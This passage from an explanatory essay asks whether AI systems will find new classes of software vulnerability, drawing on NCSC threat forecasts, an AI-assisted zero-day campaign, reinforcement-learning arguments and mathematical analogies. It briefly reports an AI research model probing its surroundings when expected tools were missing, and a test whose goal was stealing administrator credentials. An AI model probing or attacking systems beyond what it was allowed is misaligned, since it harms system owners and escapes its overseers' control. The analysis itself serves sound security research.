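Only one AI-assisted campaign outside the laboratory has been reported to use a zero-day, a previously unknown flaw. Amazon described the campaign, which targeted East Asian universities, in November 2026. Nothing in Eurasia Review's account suggests that this was a new kind of flaw, and it is unclear how much of the discovery was the agents' own work.

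The NCSC's forecast for the next two years is mostly about familiar weaknesses. In November, the agency published *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, an assessment of the threat up to 2028, alongside its Annual Review. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* reports the NCSC's judgement that attackers will likely use AI to exploit known vulnerabilities in old technology at scale by 2028. The NCSC's chief executive had already given this judgement in June.

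The agency also expects a ransomware attack using AI-powered malware on British critical infrastructure by then. The Straits Times' *Britain must expect AI-powered attack on critical infrastructure within two years* describes this as "highly likely", while techUK's *NCSC Annual Review* describes it as "likely". On the scale British intelligence analysts use, "highly likely" means roughly 80–90% and "likely" means 55–75%.

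These forecasts are reasonable given how many old weaknesses remain, but they concern criminals and hostile states, who can choose the easiest of many targets. They are less informative about an AI inside one well-defended laboratory. The NCSC draws on classified intelligence, so it has information that others lack, but its reasoning is hard to check. Its forecast also predates Zero Energy, a test that AISI had expected to last longer.

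### Learning from records, or from whatever works

One reason to expect AI systems to keep finding flaws of known kinds is the text they learn from. A language model first learns by predicting text, most of it written by people, including decades of security reports about memory corruption, injection and weak passwords. This training should make it very good at noticing more flaws of the same kinds, which is roughly what Big Sleep and Mythos did.

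Nobody had reported the zero-days before, so Mythos wasn't simply remembering them. But a model can recognise a new example of a known kind of flaw without having an idea that would surprise an expert. Human researchers also learn from old reports, and some still discover new kinds. So learning from old reports is a reason to expect mostly known kinds at first, but it doesn't establish a permanent limit.

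The opposing argument is about reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model tries different methods and training strengthens those that earn a reward, whether or not a person has used them before. The best-known demonstration is DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which in 2017 learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without studying human games. It became much stronger than the earlier program that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol, and it found some sequences of moves that human experts had not used.

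Security is harder to learn by trial and error than Go. The rules of Go give a program a complete list of legal moves, and every game produces a winner. A language model has vastly more possible actions and starts with habits it learned from human text. Training can strengthen only what the model tries. If it tries an entirely new kind of approach once in a million attempts, there is only about a 10% chance that it will do so in 100,000 attempts.

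Training also rewards familiar methods. If many training tasks contain a leaked password, the model will learn to look for leaked passwords. Training favors original methods more when familiar ones are missing or blocked, and OpenAI's research model did probe its surroundings most often when expected tools were missing.

Whether training leads a model to find new classes of flaw therefore depends a lot on how the training measures success. Training that relies on a memory-error detector can reward only the discovery of memory errors. In Zero Energy, by contrast, success meant obtaining a particular administrator's credentials, and any route would have counted. AISI used this goal to test the models, not to train them, but a developer could train a model on similar goals. Reinforcement learning would be most likely to lead to a new class of flaw if the developer used such goals on systems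 with no familiar way in.

Mathematics offers some evidence, and success there is easier to check. A proof's validity doesn't depend on how it was found, and software can verify a proof if it is written in a suitable form. But high test scores are weaker evidence of originality than they seem. The numbered tiers of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very hard problems, use questions whose writers already know the answers. Even a perfect score would show only that a model can solve difficult problems it hasn't seen, which is more like finding a new flaw of a known kind than finding a new kind of flaw.

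The open problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős are a better test, because their answers are supposed to be unknown. But it is easy to mistake a known answer for a new one. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. It had found solutions that other people had already published. The website that tracks the problems listed them as open only because the mathematician who ran it didn't know of those papers. Someone who announced a new class of software flaw could make the same mistake, because old security research is scattered across mailing lists, conference talks and secret government work.

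AI systems have since produced proofs of some Erdős problems that do appear to be new, which counts against the view that a model trained on human writing can only repeat it. But a mathematician can settle an open problem by combining known methods, just as Mythos built new attacks from known kinds of flaw. Inventing a method that opens up a new area of mathematics is much rarer. Failed attempts at a proof also don't alert anyone, whereas failed attacks on a live system can. The results make it more plausible that AI systems will eventually discover new classes of flaw, particularly in software they can study offline, but we can't tell from them when that will happen.
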